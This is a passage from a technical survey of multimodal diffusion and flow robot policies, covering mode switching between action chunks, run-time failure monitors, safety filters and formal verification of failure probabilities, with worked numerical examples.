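Policies trained from scratch on reward can keep several modes if the objective supports them. In *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Sanokowski, Patil and Khadiv trained diffusion and Gaussian policies on a version of Push-T with a reward and an entropy bonus. From random starting positions, the diffusion policy succeeded 98.3% of the time and the Gaussian policy 84.5%.

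They then varied only the block's initial angle and ran each policy 512 times per angle. At 190°, the diffusion policy succeeded 457 times by turning the block clockwise and 51 times by turning it counter-clockwise. At 192°, the split reversed, with 10 clockwise successes and 500 counter-clockwise. The Gaussian policy succeeded only 6 times at 190° and 7 times at 192°, although it almost never failed at 130° or 260°.

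The Gaussian policy's failures resemble those of the continuous policies that could not choose a side of the obstacle, but they occur from a much wider range of starting positions. An earlier version of the policy, run without noise, failed every time at every angle tested from 145° to 225°.

This is good evidence that a policy that can represent two peaks can learn to change direction where a Gaussian policy fails. The evidence that choosing at random helps is weaker, because a deterministic policy that switched abruptly at 191° might succeed just as often. The angle test also used only one training run per method, and the two policies had different networks and settings.

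The entropy bonus seems to matter as much as the diffusion network. On the small control task with two equally good actions in every state, all three of Sanokowski and colleagues' diffusion methods learned both actions, while DPPO, a diffusion method without an entropy bonus, learned only one.

### Randomness only where the robot has a choice

A robot may need several modes at a junction and only one in a narrow passage. Jia, An and colleagues (2026), in *MARS Policy*, built a flow policy that adjusts its randomness accordingly. Instead of starting from pure noise *z*, MARS starts each component *i* of the action from a blend of noise and the robot's recent actions *h*:

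xᵢ = (1 − wᵢ) hᵢ + wᵢ zᵢ.

A small network chooses each weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 from what the robot observes. Without further guidance, training would push the weights towards zero, because recent actions are usually closer to the next action than noise is. To prevent this, Jia and colleagues find the 20 moments in the data with the most similar recent actions and measure how much the next actions differ. Training penalises the policy if its starting points vary less than those next actions do. The number of flow steps also depends on the largest weight, and ranges from one, when there is little choice, to ten.

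On four real-robot tasks, MARS took about 5 milliseconds to produce an action, while ordinary flow took 28, and MARS's average success rate was about 17% higher. It used both demonstrated modes about as evenly as flow did. A policy that started only from recent actions took 3 milliseconds but always used the same mode. In a simulated navigation task where averaging two routes leads into an obstacle, that policy often got stuck near the obstacle, so randomness helped there.

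MARS measures how much actions vary, not how many modes they form, so inconsistent demonstrations of a single route could also raise the weights.

The experiments also show that ordinary flow policies can keep their modes under some conditions. A flow policy trained on 200 demonstrations of a navigation task with four passages used the passages 20, 24, 29 and 24 times in 100 runs. Adding a loss that rewarded accurate prediction of the recorded action changed the counts to 10, 36, 40 and 4. On a real cup-grasping task, the flow policy drifted towards a single grasp when Jia and colleagues cut the demonstrations from 200 to 50 or trained it for much longer, as the memorisation account would predict.

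### Why the findings differ

Whether modes can affect success depends on the task. In Yang's obstacle test, sampling stopped helping once the average of the two routes also reached the goal. Most of the benchmarks that Pan and colleagues used seem either to allow averaging in the same way or to have only one suitable action for each observation.

Whether a policy keeps its modes depends on how it is trained. Imitation learning can lose them because the data contain only one action per observation, as in the truck-unloading task, or because the network fails to learn a choice that is in the data, as in the mirrored Push-T experiment. Reward fine-tuning often drops modes that yield slightly less reward or take longer, unless something in the objective preserves them.

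Researchers also disagree partly because they count different things. Pan and colleagues found that a regression policy completed the kitchen jobs in about as many different orders as a flow policy. The regression policy gives only one action for each observation, so the variety must come from differences in what the robot observes from run to run. The policy would look multimodal if researchers counted orders over many runs, but not if they sampled its actions repeatedly at one observation.

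Whole runs from the same start can also vary without separate modes in the action distribution. Sanokowski and colleagues tested a task where a robot may stack two cubes in either order. From one difficult start, a Gaussian policy succeeded in 18 of 512 runs, and those successes included both orders. The entropy of the stacking order across those successes was 0.85 bits out of a possible 1. Multiplying by the success rate gives 0.03 bits, compared with 0.42 bits for a diffusion policy that succeeded 492 times.

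Small samples distort the measures as well. Jia and colleagues score balance between two modes as

γ = 2 min(n₁, n₂)/(n₁ + n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of successful runs in each mode. They ran some tasks only ten times. A policy that chose each mode with exactly equal probability and always succeeded would average about 0.75 over ten runs, not 1, so a difference between 0.8 and 1 means little.

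### Checking that an alternative exists

Suppose an engineer must choose among three policies for a robot that can take two routes. The left route may become blocked after training, and the robot would not be able to see the blockage.

| Policy | Overall success | Entropy of route choice (bits) | Average success per route | Success on first try if left is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left, never fails | 100% | 0 | 50% | 0% |
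| 90% left, never fails; 10% right, succeeds 40% of the time | 94% | 0.47 | 70% | 4% |
| 50% each way, succeeds 90% of the time on both | 90% | 1 | 90% | 45% |

The higher a policy's overall success, the worse it copes with the blockage. The second policy looks fairly varied when measured by entropy, but its alternative route usually fails. Measuring success separately for each route reveals the problem, and *Physical AI* recommends evaluating multimodal policies this way.

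All three could use the same diffusion network, so the architecture doesn't show that a robot has an alternative when it needs one. A safety system that rejects an unsafe action and resamples may keep getting the same action. Engineers need to sample the trained policy repeatedly from the same observation, with the settings used in deployment, and check that each alternative works. They should repeat the test after any fine-tuning. They should also run it in the states where the robot may need to change course, because two degrees of rotation cut the clockwise successes from 457 to 10 in the Push-T experiment.

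## What can go wrong when the policy runs, and can it be caught?

A policy that can take either of two good routes can crash by switching between them. Suppose a vehicle on the centre line is five steps from an obstacle that extends 0.5 metres to each side, and each step shifts the vehicle 0.2 metres left or right. Five shifts in the same direction carry it well clear. But if the policy samples left or right with equal probability at every step, opposite shifts cancel, and 20 of the 32 possible sequences end in a collision. Each shift in those sequences would have been safe if the other four had gone the same way.

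Most policies would do better than this, because they observe where the vehicle is. Drivers who have moved left usually continue left, and a policy that imitates them will tend to do the same. If the policy always keeps moving outwards once the vehicle is 0.4 metres from the line, the collision rate falls from 62.5% to 25%. The remaining collisions happen when the first two shifts cancel and so do the next two.

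### Fewer draws, slower reactions

An action chunk commits the vehicle to several shifts at once. The table repeats the example with chunks of different lengths, assuming each step takes 0.2 seconds.

| Steps per chunk | Collisions if every draw is 50:50 | Collisions if the policy commits at 0.4 m | Longest wait before reacting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 25% | 0.2 s |
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 0.4 s |
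| 5 | 0% | 0% | 1.0 s |

The last column matters if something changes during a chunk, because the vehicle finishes the chunk before it responds to a new observation. At 5 metres per second, it travels 5 metres during the longest wait. Two steps per chunk are enough here for a policy that commits, but smaller shifts would require longer chunks.

One response, used in *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026), is to execute more of each chunk while a robot arm is reaching for an object and less while it is grasping or placing it. *CALVIN-MAX* (2026) measures how much slow reactions reduce success by making the same change to a scene either before a robot starts an instruction or while it is carrying it out. Because the change is identical, any difference in success comes from its timing.

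Large models also add delay. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) cites a model with 3 billion parameters that needs 46 milliseconds before it starts denoising, on a robot that expects a command every 20 milliseconds. In the paper's example of the danger, a robot's current chunk of actions goes above an obstacle and the next chunk goes below it. The new chunk arrives seven steps after the computation starts. Jumping to it would require a very high acceleration, and blending the two chunks produces poor actions in between.

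### Joining one chunk to the next

Policies usually predict more actions than the robot executes, so consecutive chunks overlap. Real-time chunking, which Black and colleagues proposed as a remedy, uses this overlap. While the policy computes a new chunk, the robot executes the next few actions from the old one. The method fixes those actions and generates the rest of the new chunk to fit them, much as image software fills in a missing part of a picture.

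Fixing only those few actions often still let the policy switch routes, so the method also pulls later actions towards the old plan, with weights that decrease along the chunk. With 16 actions per chunk and a delay of four steps, the first four weights are 1, the next seven fall from 0.71 to 0.01, and the last five are zero because the old plan doesn't cover those actions. On real two-armed robots, the method worked with delays of more than 300 milliseconds and performed the same motion 20% faster than a robot that paused to compute each chunk.

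In *SEAM*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the problem on ten long tasks from LIBERO. They used π0.5, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. The model predicts 50 actions at a time, and the robot executes ten before the model samples again with fresh noise. Their jerk metric measures how abruptly the commands change from one step to the next.

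| Method | Success | Jerk between chunks | Jerk within chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent chunks | 94.8% | 0.195 | 0.094 |
| Averaging overlapping chunks | 82.7% | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Real-time chunking | 95.1% | 0.090 | 0.075 |
| SEAM | 95.7% | 0.141 | 0.074 |

Averaging gave the smoothest motion and the lowest success rate. Zhan and colleagues attribute such failures to blending incompatible modes, although averaging also keeps old predictions in use for longer. With 1,300 runs per method, the other three success rates differ by no more than chance could explain. Jerk between chunks is an imperfect sign of mode switching, because two chunks can follow the same route without lining up.

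SEAM adds a small correction after each flow step. If *p* is the old plan and *t* runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished action, the correction is

x ← x − 2λt(x − t p),

with λ = 0.1. It takes almost no extra computation, while real-time chunking adds 22% to the time needed to generate a chunk.

A weak correction can bring back mode averaging. In the steering example, suppose the old plan passes the obstacle on the left, at −1, and the policy uses ten flow steps. A new noise draw of 0.40 would normally lead to the right, but the correction brings the action to −1. A draw of 1.00 still leads toward +1, and the final correction pulls the finished action back to 0.6, just clear of the obstacle. With λ = 0.13, the action would end at 0.48, inside the obstacle.

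Other methods address the independent draws directly. *Execution-Aligned Progressive Noise for Consistent Asynchronous Replanning in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) keeps the noise correlated from one chunk to the next. *Adaptive Mean Flow for Responsive Closed-Loop Robot Control* (2026) starts each new prediction near the previous path, so the robot can replan quickly without long chunks. *Temporal Action Selection for Action Chunking* (2025) keeps candidate actions from several recent chunks and selects one instead of averaging them.

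### An alarm that allows for variety

A run-time monitor raises an alarm when a policy seems to be failing during operation. Variation in the sampled actions is a poor test for a multimodal policy, because its actions can also vary widely when it is working well. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) presented an early solution called Sentinel. Its main component, STAC, checks whether the policy's distribution of plans stays consistent over time.

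Each time the policy samples a new chunk, STAC draws a whole batch of possible chunks. It compares the part that overlaps with the previous batch and adds the distance between the two distributions to a running total:

η = Σᵢ D(previous planᵢ, new planᵢ).

The table uses the steering example to show why variety alone need not raise an alarm. The distance shown is the Wasserstein distance (how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other). STAC uses other distances, but they are also zero when the two distributions match.

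| Previous plans | New plans | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Half left, half right | Half left, half right | 0 |
| All left | All left | 0 |
| Half left, half right | All left | 1 |
| All left | All right | 2 |

The total rises somewhat when a policy settles on one side, but this also happens in the successful runs used to set the alarm threshold. Agia and colleagues recorded 50 successful runs for each simulated task and used a form of conformal calibration, setting the threshold at the 95th percentile of those runs' final totals. If new successful runs resemble the recorded ones, at most about 5% of them should trigger the alarm.

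In Push-T, the block-pushing task, only STAC exceeded 90% balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raise no alarm. In another simulation, two robots had to close a box, sometimes of an unfamiliar size. STAC detected 99% of failures and raised no alarm in 94% of successes, while a monitor based on output variance detected only 26% of failures. Monitors designed to detect unfamiliar images raised an alarm in every run with the unfamiliar boxes, including the 41% that succeeded.

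STAC misses failures in which the policy consistently does the wrong thing. When most failures were of this kind, it detected 44%. Sentinel therefore adds a vision-language model, which judges from video whether the robot is making progress. Together they detected 93%, though the vision-language model took 14 seconds on average to respond. On a real robot pushing a chair, STAC alone detected eight of ten failures, and the combination detected all ten. Each raised one false alarm in ten successful runs.

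STAC can also miss the failure described at the start of this section. If the policy keeps giving left and right equal probability at every step, its distribution never changes and the distance stays at zero, even while the executed actions alternate. STAC can be too slow as well. Agia and colleagues designed Sentinel to detect failures as they occur, not to predict them. With the unfamiliar boxes, STAC's alarms came after 14.7 seconds on average, which is far too late for a vehicle one second from an obstacle.

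### Judging the chunks the robot receives

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, compare the chunks that the policy actually sends to the robot, without drawing extra samples. Their monitor uses two signals:

- **Disagreement** is the mean squared difference between the overlapping parts of the last two chunks.
- **Magnitude** is the overall size of the commands in the newest chunk, since oversized corrections often come before a failure.

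In the steering example, a switch from −1 to +1 gives a disagreement of 4 even if the underlying distribution has not changed, so ActProbe can detect the alternation that STAC misses. But a harmless switch far from the obstacle gets the same score as a dangerous one close to it, so the monitor has to learn which patterns precede failure. It does this with a small recurrent network, using a description of each task and 50 recorded runs labelled as successes or failures, whereas STAC needs only successful runs.

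Huang and colleagues tested how well the monitors worked in the first quarter of a run. The score, AUC, is the probability that a monitor rates a failed run as more suspicious than a successful one, so guessing gives 50%. The monitors were not trained on the tasks in this table.

| Policy and simulator | ActProbe | STAC with single samples | SAFE-MLP (reads the policy's internal activity) |
|---|---|---|---|
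| π0, LIBERO | 71.4% | 65.2% | 58.9% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 73.8% | not applicable | 67.9% |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | 76.3% | 73.8% | 61.5% |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 73.8% | 66.0% | 71.0% |

ActProbe led on all four, but an AUC of about 74% still leaves many errors. Huang and colleagues set the alarm so that up to 15% of successful runs should trigger it. If a robot fails in 10% of its runs and the monitor catches 70% of those failures, 7% of all runs trigger a correct alarm. At the 15% limit, another 13.5% trigger a false one, so about two in three alarms are false.

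The real-robot results were much weaker. Huang and colleagues applied the monitor to recordings of a humanoid robot on two unfamiliar picking tasks, with 12 runs each. They counted a verdict as correct if the monitor detected a failure or raised no alarm during a success. ActProbe was correct in 6 runs on one task and 5 on the other, compared with 2 and 3 for SAFE-MLP and 0 and 1 for single-sample STAC. But 11 correct out of 24 is still poor, since the better of two fixed strategies, always raising an alarm or never raising one, would be correct in at least 12. The 13 errors combine missed failures and false alarms. All three monitors used thresholds from a simulated arm, which may explain much of the error.

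False alarms do less harm in training. When Huang and colleagues used a version of ActProbe to end simulated practice runs that seemed likely to fail, a policy reached the same success rate with 2.9 times fewer interactions.

### Why a sideways nudge can backfire

A safety filter checks each proposed action and changes it if necessary, so it can act even when a policy has ignored the safety limits imposed in training. A common type uses a control barrier function, *B*, which is positive in safe states. The filter picks the action closest to the policy's proposal that satisfies

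B(next state) ≥ α B(current state),

where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.9, each step may use up at most a tenth of the remaining margin.

Near an obstacle, the closest permitted action is often a small move to the side. In the steering example, a filter that picks the nearest safe command would change 0.3 to 0.5. It would also change 0.02 to 0.5 and −0.02 to −0.5, so a tiny difference in the proposed command would determine the steering direction.

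*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer et al., 2025) identifies a further problem for policies trained by imitation. The demonstrations were recorded without a filter correcting the robot's motion, so after a few sideways corrections the robot may be in a position that appears nowhere in the data, where the policy's next proposal is unreliable.

### Braking along the planned path

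Their alternative, PACS, changes the robot's speed and leaves its path alone. It works as follows:

1. PACS turns the policy's action chunk into a smooth path through all the planned positions.
2. Up to 1,000 times a second, it considers continuing a little further along this path and then braking to a stop on it.
3. It computes every position that the robot and nearby moving objects could occupy in that time.
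4. If the motion meets the safety limit in every case, the robot continues. Otherwise, it carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

The robot therefore always has a verified stop available if it starts in a safe state. The limit can forbid contact unless the robot is at rest, or allow gentle contact. For example, in a test where the robot put food into a mouth, the limit on impact energy was 0.001 joules.

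The guarantee depends on known limits on the objects' speed and acceleration, sensor delay, measurement errors, and how far the robot strays from its planned path. It does not ensure that the robot finishes its task. Römer and colleagues designed PACS for moving objects, which usually get out of the way, and left obstacles that stay in place to future work.

Moving slowly could itself be unfamiliar to the policy, so Römer and colleagues gave it camera images and joint angles but no speeds. A slow robot then looks to the policy much like a fast one in the same position.

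| Test | Barrier-function filter | PACS | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three simulated tasks, average success | 4% | 69–72% | 70% |
| Sorting blocks beside a person, real robot | 43% | 80% | 77% |

The unfiltered simulated robot used the same path planning as PACS. It succeeded 91% of the time with its original controller, so planning the path in joint angles reduced performance more than the filter did. In real-robot tests on three tasks, the unfiltered robot broke a safety limit in every run and was in an unsafe state 56% of the time. Römer and colleagues recorded no violations with PACS.

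### Filtering from camera images

Some dangers are hard to express as distances and speeds. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies a robot arm that has to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. Its filter, LatentCBF, compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and learns to predict how actions change it. People label whether recorded images show a failure, and the filter learns a worst-case safety value for each action, much like the safety critics used in training.

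Yes-or-no labels made the learned value stay nearly flat until just before a spill and then drop abruptly, so the filter could not distinguish a slightly risky action from a safe one until it was almost too late. Nakamura and colleagues added a penalty for steep changes, which cut the largest single-step change in the underlying danger score from 1.2 to 0.17 in a simulated driving task. They also trained the safety value on actions from both the task policy and a cautious backup policy. At run time, the filter scores 7,600 possible actions in about 10 milliseconds and chooses a safe one close to the proposed one.

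The task policy was deliberately trained on both safe and unsafe demonstrations, then tested 20 times from each of three starting positions. From one of them, the policy had several ways to grasp the bag.

| Filter | Spills, all starts | Stalls, all starts | Success, all starts | Stalls, several grasps | Success, several grasps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% | 0% | 15% |
| Switch to the backup policy when in danger | 0% | 62% | 38% | 95% | 5% |
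| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% | 60% | 40% |

All of LatentCBF's stalls happened from the start where several grasps were possible. It prevented every spill from that start, but the robot usually failed to lift the bag. Nakamura and colleagues observed that the filter sometimes pushed the policy into unfamiliar situations in these runs, as Römer and colleagues had warned. LatentCBF offers no formal guarantee because it learns both its model of the world and its safety values.

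### Stuck in a safe place

A filter can also trap a robot without pushing it anywhere unfamiliar. Suppose a robot is heading for a goal directly behind a round obstacle. The controller commands it straight ahead, and the filter removes the part of the command that would cause a collision. Nothing is left of the command, so the robot stops and stays there indefinitely.

*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) describes how safety filters can create resting points away from the goal, even when the original controller would always reach it. Filters can also make a system circle forever or drift away without limit. For a linear controller and a single round obstacle, the best possible result is one unstable resting point, such as a saddle point, which traps the robot from only a few starting positions. A stable resting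 point is worse because it attracts the robot from a whole region of starting positions.

Chen and colleagues adjusted the controller and the filter together, using simulated runs to penalise paths that stayed far from the goal. In a scene with five obstacles, the original controller and filter had three stable unwanted resting points and one unstable one. After training, all the remaining unwanted resting points were unstable, and every simulated run reached the goal. These examples were two-dimensional and used a robot whose velocity the controller sets directly, so they are weak evidence about arms with many joints.

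A policy with two modes might escape more easily from the point behind the obstacle, because it could propose a move to the left or right, which the filter would allow. But if it sampled a different side at every step, it could move back and forth there instead of escaping.

### Choosing the noise instead of drawing it

In a diffusion or flow policy, the noise draw determines which mode the robot uses, so fixing or choosing the noise can prevent random switching between modes. *Two-Steps Diffusion Policy for Robotic Manipulation via Genetic Denoising* (2025) argues that a robot can use the same solution every time it runs, as long as it succeeds.

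The usual choice for fixed noise is zero, its most likely value. Zero worked about as well as random noise in Pan and colleagues' tests. In the steering example, however, it sends the vehicle straight into the obstacle, while a constant draw of 0.40 steers it to the right every time. *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026) searches for a single noise vector that performs well and reuses it throughout. In an obstacle-avoidance task, 300 constant vectors produced a broad range of routes, so a designer could test them and keep a good one.

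Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Generative Reinforcement Learning into Stable Robotic Controller*, choose the noise according to the state. Their method, SteerGenPO, first trains a generative policy by reward with random noise, using an algorithm called GenPO. It then freezes that policy and trains a second network to select the noise input, with a reward of

r(s, a) − λ‖z‖².

The penalty keeps the selected noise *z* close to values the policy was trained on. When the robot runs, the second network outputs one value of *z* for each state, so the whole controller is deterministic.

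| Simulated task | PPO | GenPO | SteerGenPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 145.8 | 171.8 | 195.9 |
| Humanoid | 118.0 | 196.6 | 222.5 |
| Franka arm | 114.6 | 147.3 | 150.4 |
| Anymal-D | 13.4 | 20.6 | 24.1 |
| Unitree Go2 | 18.7 | 26.7 | 28.7 |
| Unitree H1 | 26.3 | 25.0 | 27.7 |

The figures are average returns over five training runs. SteerGenPO did best on every task, but removing randomness explains only part of the gain, because its second network also learns from reward. When Wang and colleagues compared noise inputs for the same frozen policy, learned noise did best, zero noise also did well, and random noise gave lower and less consistent returns. They also used the controller to make a real Unitree G1 humanoid walk, but they report no measurements of how steady it was.

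A deterministic controller makes no random draws that could cause it to switch sides, although sensor noise can still make it alternate. It has no second action to try if the first one fails. Engineers who want both steadiness and alternatives could keep several tested noise vectors and change to another only after a failure.

### What a bystander can predict

People near a robot need to know which way it will go, and a safe action doesn't always show them. Suppose a delivery robot meets a pedestrian in a corridor, picks a side at random and stops whenever contact is possible. It never hits anyone, but a pedestrian who guesses the side will be wrong half the time, and the two will then block each other's way. A robot that always keeps right is easier to predict, but if its sensors miss a low shelf on the right, it will hit the shelf every time.

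PACS makes motion predictable only for short periods. It keeps the robot on the path of its current chunk, so a person who sees the arm slow down can expect it to continue in the same direction. But the real robot executed only six actions from each chunk, at 33 milliseconds each, so a newly sampled chunk could set a different path about every 0.2 seconds. PACS would allow the new path as long as the robot could still stop safely.

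The corridor robot could solve this by sampling a side once and keeping to it until the pedestrian has passed. It would still use both sides over a day, and each pedestrian would see which side it had taken in time to step the other way.

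## What can be proved about a policy that samples its actions?

A test run shows what a policy did from one starting state with one sequence of random draws. Formal verification instead tries to prove a property for every starting state in a chosen set. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification from falsification, which searches for a failing case but does not prove the property if it finds none.

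For a policy that samples its actions, two different properties are worth proving:

- Every action that the policy could sample is safe.
- From every starting state in the set, the probability of failure within *k* steps is at most *p*.

A policy can fail the first property and still satisfy the second. The steering policy with one narrow bell curve centred on +1 fails the first because a bell curve gives some probability to every command, including those that cause a collision. It satisfies the second with a useful limit. The obstacle's edge, at 0.5, is five standard deviations away, so about one draw in 3.5 million causes a collision, and the chance of any collision in 10,000 such decisions is at most 0.3%.

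### Why "every action" usually fails

Policies that choose from a list of actions have the same problem as policies that sample from a bell curve. They usually turn the network's scores into probabilities with a softmax, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of the score. An exponential is never zero, so every listed action can occur in every state. The first property then holds only if no sequence of listed actions could cause a failure, in which case the policy makes no difference to safety.

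Clipping confines the commands to a fixed range. Tang and colleagues clip each component of the action to the range from −1 to 1. This helps when only the extreme commands are dangerous, but here the commands in the middle of the range lead into the obstacle. If the policy is a mixture of two bell curves, the designer can clip each curve separately. Clipping the right-hand curve at four standard deviations on either side of its mean leaves commands from 0.6 to 1.4, which are all safe.

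A flow policy that can pass an obstacle on either side has no separate curves to clip, and there are always some noise draws that lead it into the obstacle. A filter that checks each action at run time can make the first property hold for the actions the robot executes, but not for those the policy proposes.

### Bounding the chance of failure

Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tackle the second property for policies that choose from a short list of actions. They assume that the policy sees the exact state, that a known function E(s, a) gives the next state, and that nothing except the policy is random. From a single starting state, the probability of failure follows from a recursion:

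Pₖ(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Pₖ₋₁(E(s, a)),

where P is 1 in a failure state and 0 in a safe state with no steps left. With two actions and seven steps, there are only 128 possible runs to add up. But a set of starting states contains infinitely many, each with its own probabilities, so the method works with whole regions of states:

1. Cover the starting states with polyhedra, which are regions with flat sides. Rectangles limit each variable separately, octagons add diagonal sides, and template polyhedra have sides in whatever directions the designer chose beforehand.
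2. Find the lowest and highest probability of each action anywhere in a region.
3. If the gap between those two probabilities exceeds a threshold φ for any action, split the region and repeat step 2 on the pieces.
4. For each piece and each action, compute a polyhedron that contains every possible next state. Continue from there until *k* steps are complete.
5. Work backwards from the last step to find the highest probability of failure that the intervals allow.

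The second step uses integer programming, a kind of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unit in these networks outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so a 0-or-1 variable can represent whether the unit is on. Softmax does not fit this kind of program, so Bacci and Parker find the lowest and highest score for each action and then convert the scores to probabilities.

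Suppose that within one region the score for "left" ranges from 1.0 to 1.4 and the score for "right" from 0.6 to 0.8. The probability of going left is at most 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or 0.69, using the highest left score and the lowest right score. It is at least 1/(1 + e^−0.2), or 0.55, using the lowest left score and the highest right score. If those extreme scores occur at different points in the region, this interval is wider than the policy's true range.

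The program chooses where to split a region by sampling 1,000 states, looking up the policy's probabilities there, and picking the cut that best separates states where an action is likely from those where it is not.

The finished model is an interval Markov decision process. It has a finite number of regions, and each transition between them has a range of probabilities instead of a single one. The final calculation finds the highest probability of failure over all choices of a piece within each region and of probabilities within each range. Bacci and Parker prove that this value is never lower than the true probability of failure from any state in the starting region.

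### A two-step example

Suppose a vehicle starts within 0.05 metres of the centre line, two steps from an obstacle that extends 0.5 metres to each side of the line. Each step shifts the vehicle 0.3 metres left or right. It avoids the obstacle if both shifts are in the same direction, but crashes if they are in opposite directions, because they cancel out. The policy usually chooses the same direction for both steps.

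| Starting position (metres) | Chance of going left first | Chance of turning back after left | Chance of turning back after right | Upper bound on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 to 0.05 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.160 |
| −0.05 to 0 | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.02 to 0.05 | 0.12 to 0.20 | 0.125 |
| 0 to 0.05 | 0.40 to 0.50 | 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.12 | 0.112 |

In the first row, turning back is more likely after a shift to the right, so the opponent makes the first shift go right as often as the interval allows. The bound is 0.40 × 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.16.

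Splitting the starting region at the centre line lowers the bound to 0.125, the larger value in the two remaining rows, without changing the policy. The first calculation gave a higher bound because it combined two probabilities that never apply to the same vehicle. The 60% chance of going right occurs only at the right-hand end of the region, and the 20% chance of turning back occurs only for vehicles that start at the left-hand end.

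### Twelve bounds for one policy

Bacci and Parker tested networks with two hidden layers on three simulated tasks. A bouncing-ball policy with 32 units per layer decides at each step whether to hit the ball. A cruise-control policy with 64 units per layer chooses between speeding up and braking. A pendulum policy, also with 64 units per layer, pushes left, pushes right or does nothing. The horizons were 20, 7 and 6 steps respectively, typically the longest a desktop computer could handle within three hours.

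In cruise control, a car follows another that drives at a constant 28 metres per second, and fails if it reaches the car ahead. The table shows bounds on the probability of failure within seven steps. "Merged" means that the program saved time by reusing an earlier region when a new one lay entirely inside it.

| Region shape | Threshold φ | Bound, merged | Minutes | Bound, not merged | Minutes |
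|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | 0.5 | 0.62 | 29 | 0.17 | 64 |
| Rectangle | 0.33 | 0.084 | 85 | 0.040 | 176 |
| Octagon | 0.5 | 0.12 | 30 | 0.12 | 52 |
| Octagon | 0.33 | 0.078 | 60 | 0.031 | 152 |
| Template | 0.5 | 0.53 | 34 | 0.16 | 48 |
| Template | 0.33 | 0.47 | 70 | 0.038 | 113 |

All twelve bounds are valid, so the true worst-case probability is at most 0.031, and the bound of 0.62 is at least twenty times that probability. A high bound is therefore not evidence that the policy is dangerous.

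The settings explain most of the looseness. A higher φ leaves wide intervals, from which the opponent can pick unfavourable values at every step. Merging replaces a small region with a larger one, which may contain riskier states. A polyhedron whose shape fits the reachable states badly also includes states the vehicle never visits, some of which lead to failure. Bacci and Parker suspect this is why the template polyhedra did badly with merging, since the polyhedra grouped large areas together and eventually overlapped the failure states.

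A policy's action probabilities are hard to bound where they change quickly from one state to the next, as they do when a policy switches sides near a centre line. An even split between left and right does not by itself make them hard to bound, because an interval from 0.49 to 0.51 is narrow.

The effect of shape is clearest in the ball task. From the wider set of starting heights and speeds, merged rectangles gave a bound of 0.63, unmerged rectangles 0.006, and octagons zero. The zero is a little odd because a softmax policy gives every action some probability. If it is exact, no sequence of hits and misses could stop the ball within 20 steps, so the proof would hold for any policy. Or the program may have rounded a tiny probability to zero. On the pendulum, the bound was 0.057 with or without merging, and attempts with a smaller φ ran out of time.

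The short horizon is a more serious limit than the loose bounds. In one of the cruise-control starts, a car is 3 metres behind another and travelling 4 metres per second faster. Even if it brakes from the first moment at the permitted 1 metre per second squared, it hits the other car after about 0.84 seconds. Bounds as low as 0.031 are possible only because the seven-step horizon ends before then. The policy is almost certainly safe during those seven steps, which last less than a second, but from some starts a later crash is unavoidable.

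### What diffusion and flow policies add

This method is hard to extend to a diffusion or flow policy because it needs a finite list of actions, each with a probability. These policies output continuous actions, whose probabilities are hard to compute. Dividing each action component into ten intervals would give a finite list, but for a robot with seven action components, the list of possible ten-action chunks would have 10⁷⁰ entries.

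A generative policy also runs its network many times for each action, and the verifier uses the output bounds from one pass as the input bounds for the next. Suppose a number *x* lies between −1 and 1, and each of four steps moves it a quarter of the way towards zero. The true range shrinks to ±0.32. But if the verifier treats the two copies of *x* in *x* − *x*/4 as unrelated numbers, its computed range grows to ±1.25 after one step and ±2.44 after four.

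The third difficulty is the number of noise values. Writing the policy as a = f(s, z) turns it into an ordinary network that takes the noise z as extra input, and verifiers can already accept such networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which a network generates a camera image from a distance and a noise vector, but the benchmark has only five inputs in total. A flow policy that produces ten actions with seven components each needs 70 noise values, and a diffusion policy with the same output that adds fresh noise at each of 100 steps needs about 7,000.

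If the noise is a random input, safety can be measured as the probability that the output is safe. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes a guaranteed range for this probability by dividing the inputs into provably safe, provably unsafe and undecided regions, then refining the undecided ones.

Suppose a verifier proves that the four-step flow policy from the steering example avoids the obstacle for every noise draw more than 0.06 from zero and hits it for every draw within 0.04 of zero. The first group has a probability of 95.2% and the second 3.2%, so the chance of a safe pass is between 95.2% and 96.8%. Checking narrower intervals would tighten the range towards the true value of about 96%.

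This calculation covers one decision in one state. A proof for whole runs has to cover regions of states and many decisions, and its bounds loosen over the run. *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (2025) bounds the full distribution of a network's output, but it requires the random inputs to stay inside a bounded box and leaves larger networks to future work. *SAVER* (2024) allows unbounded random inputs but relies on sampling.

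### The nearest thing to a direct proof

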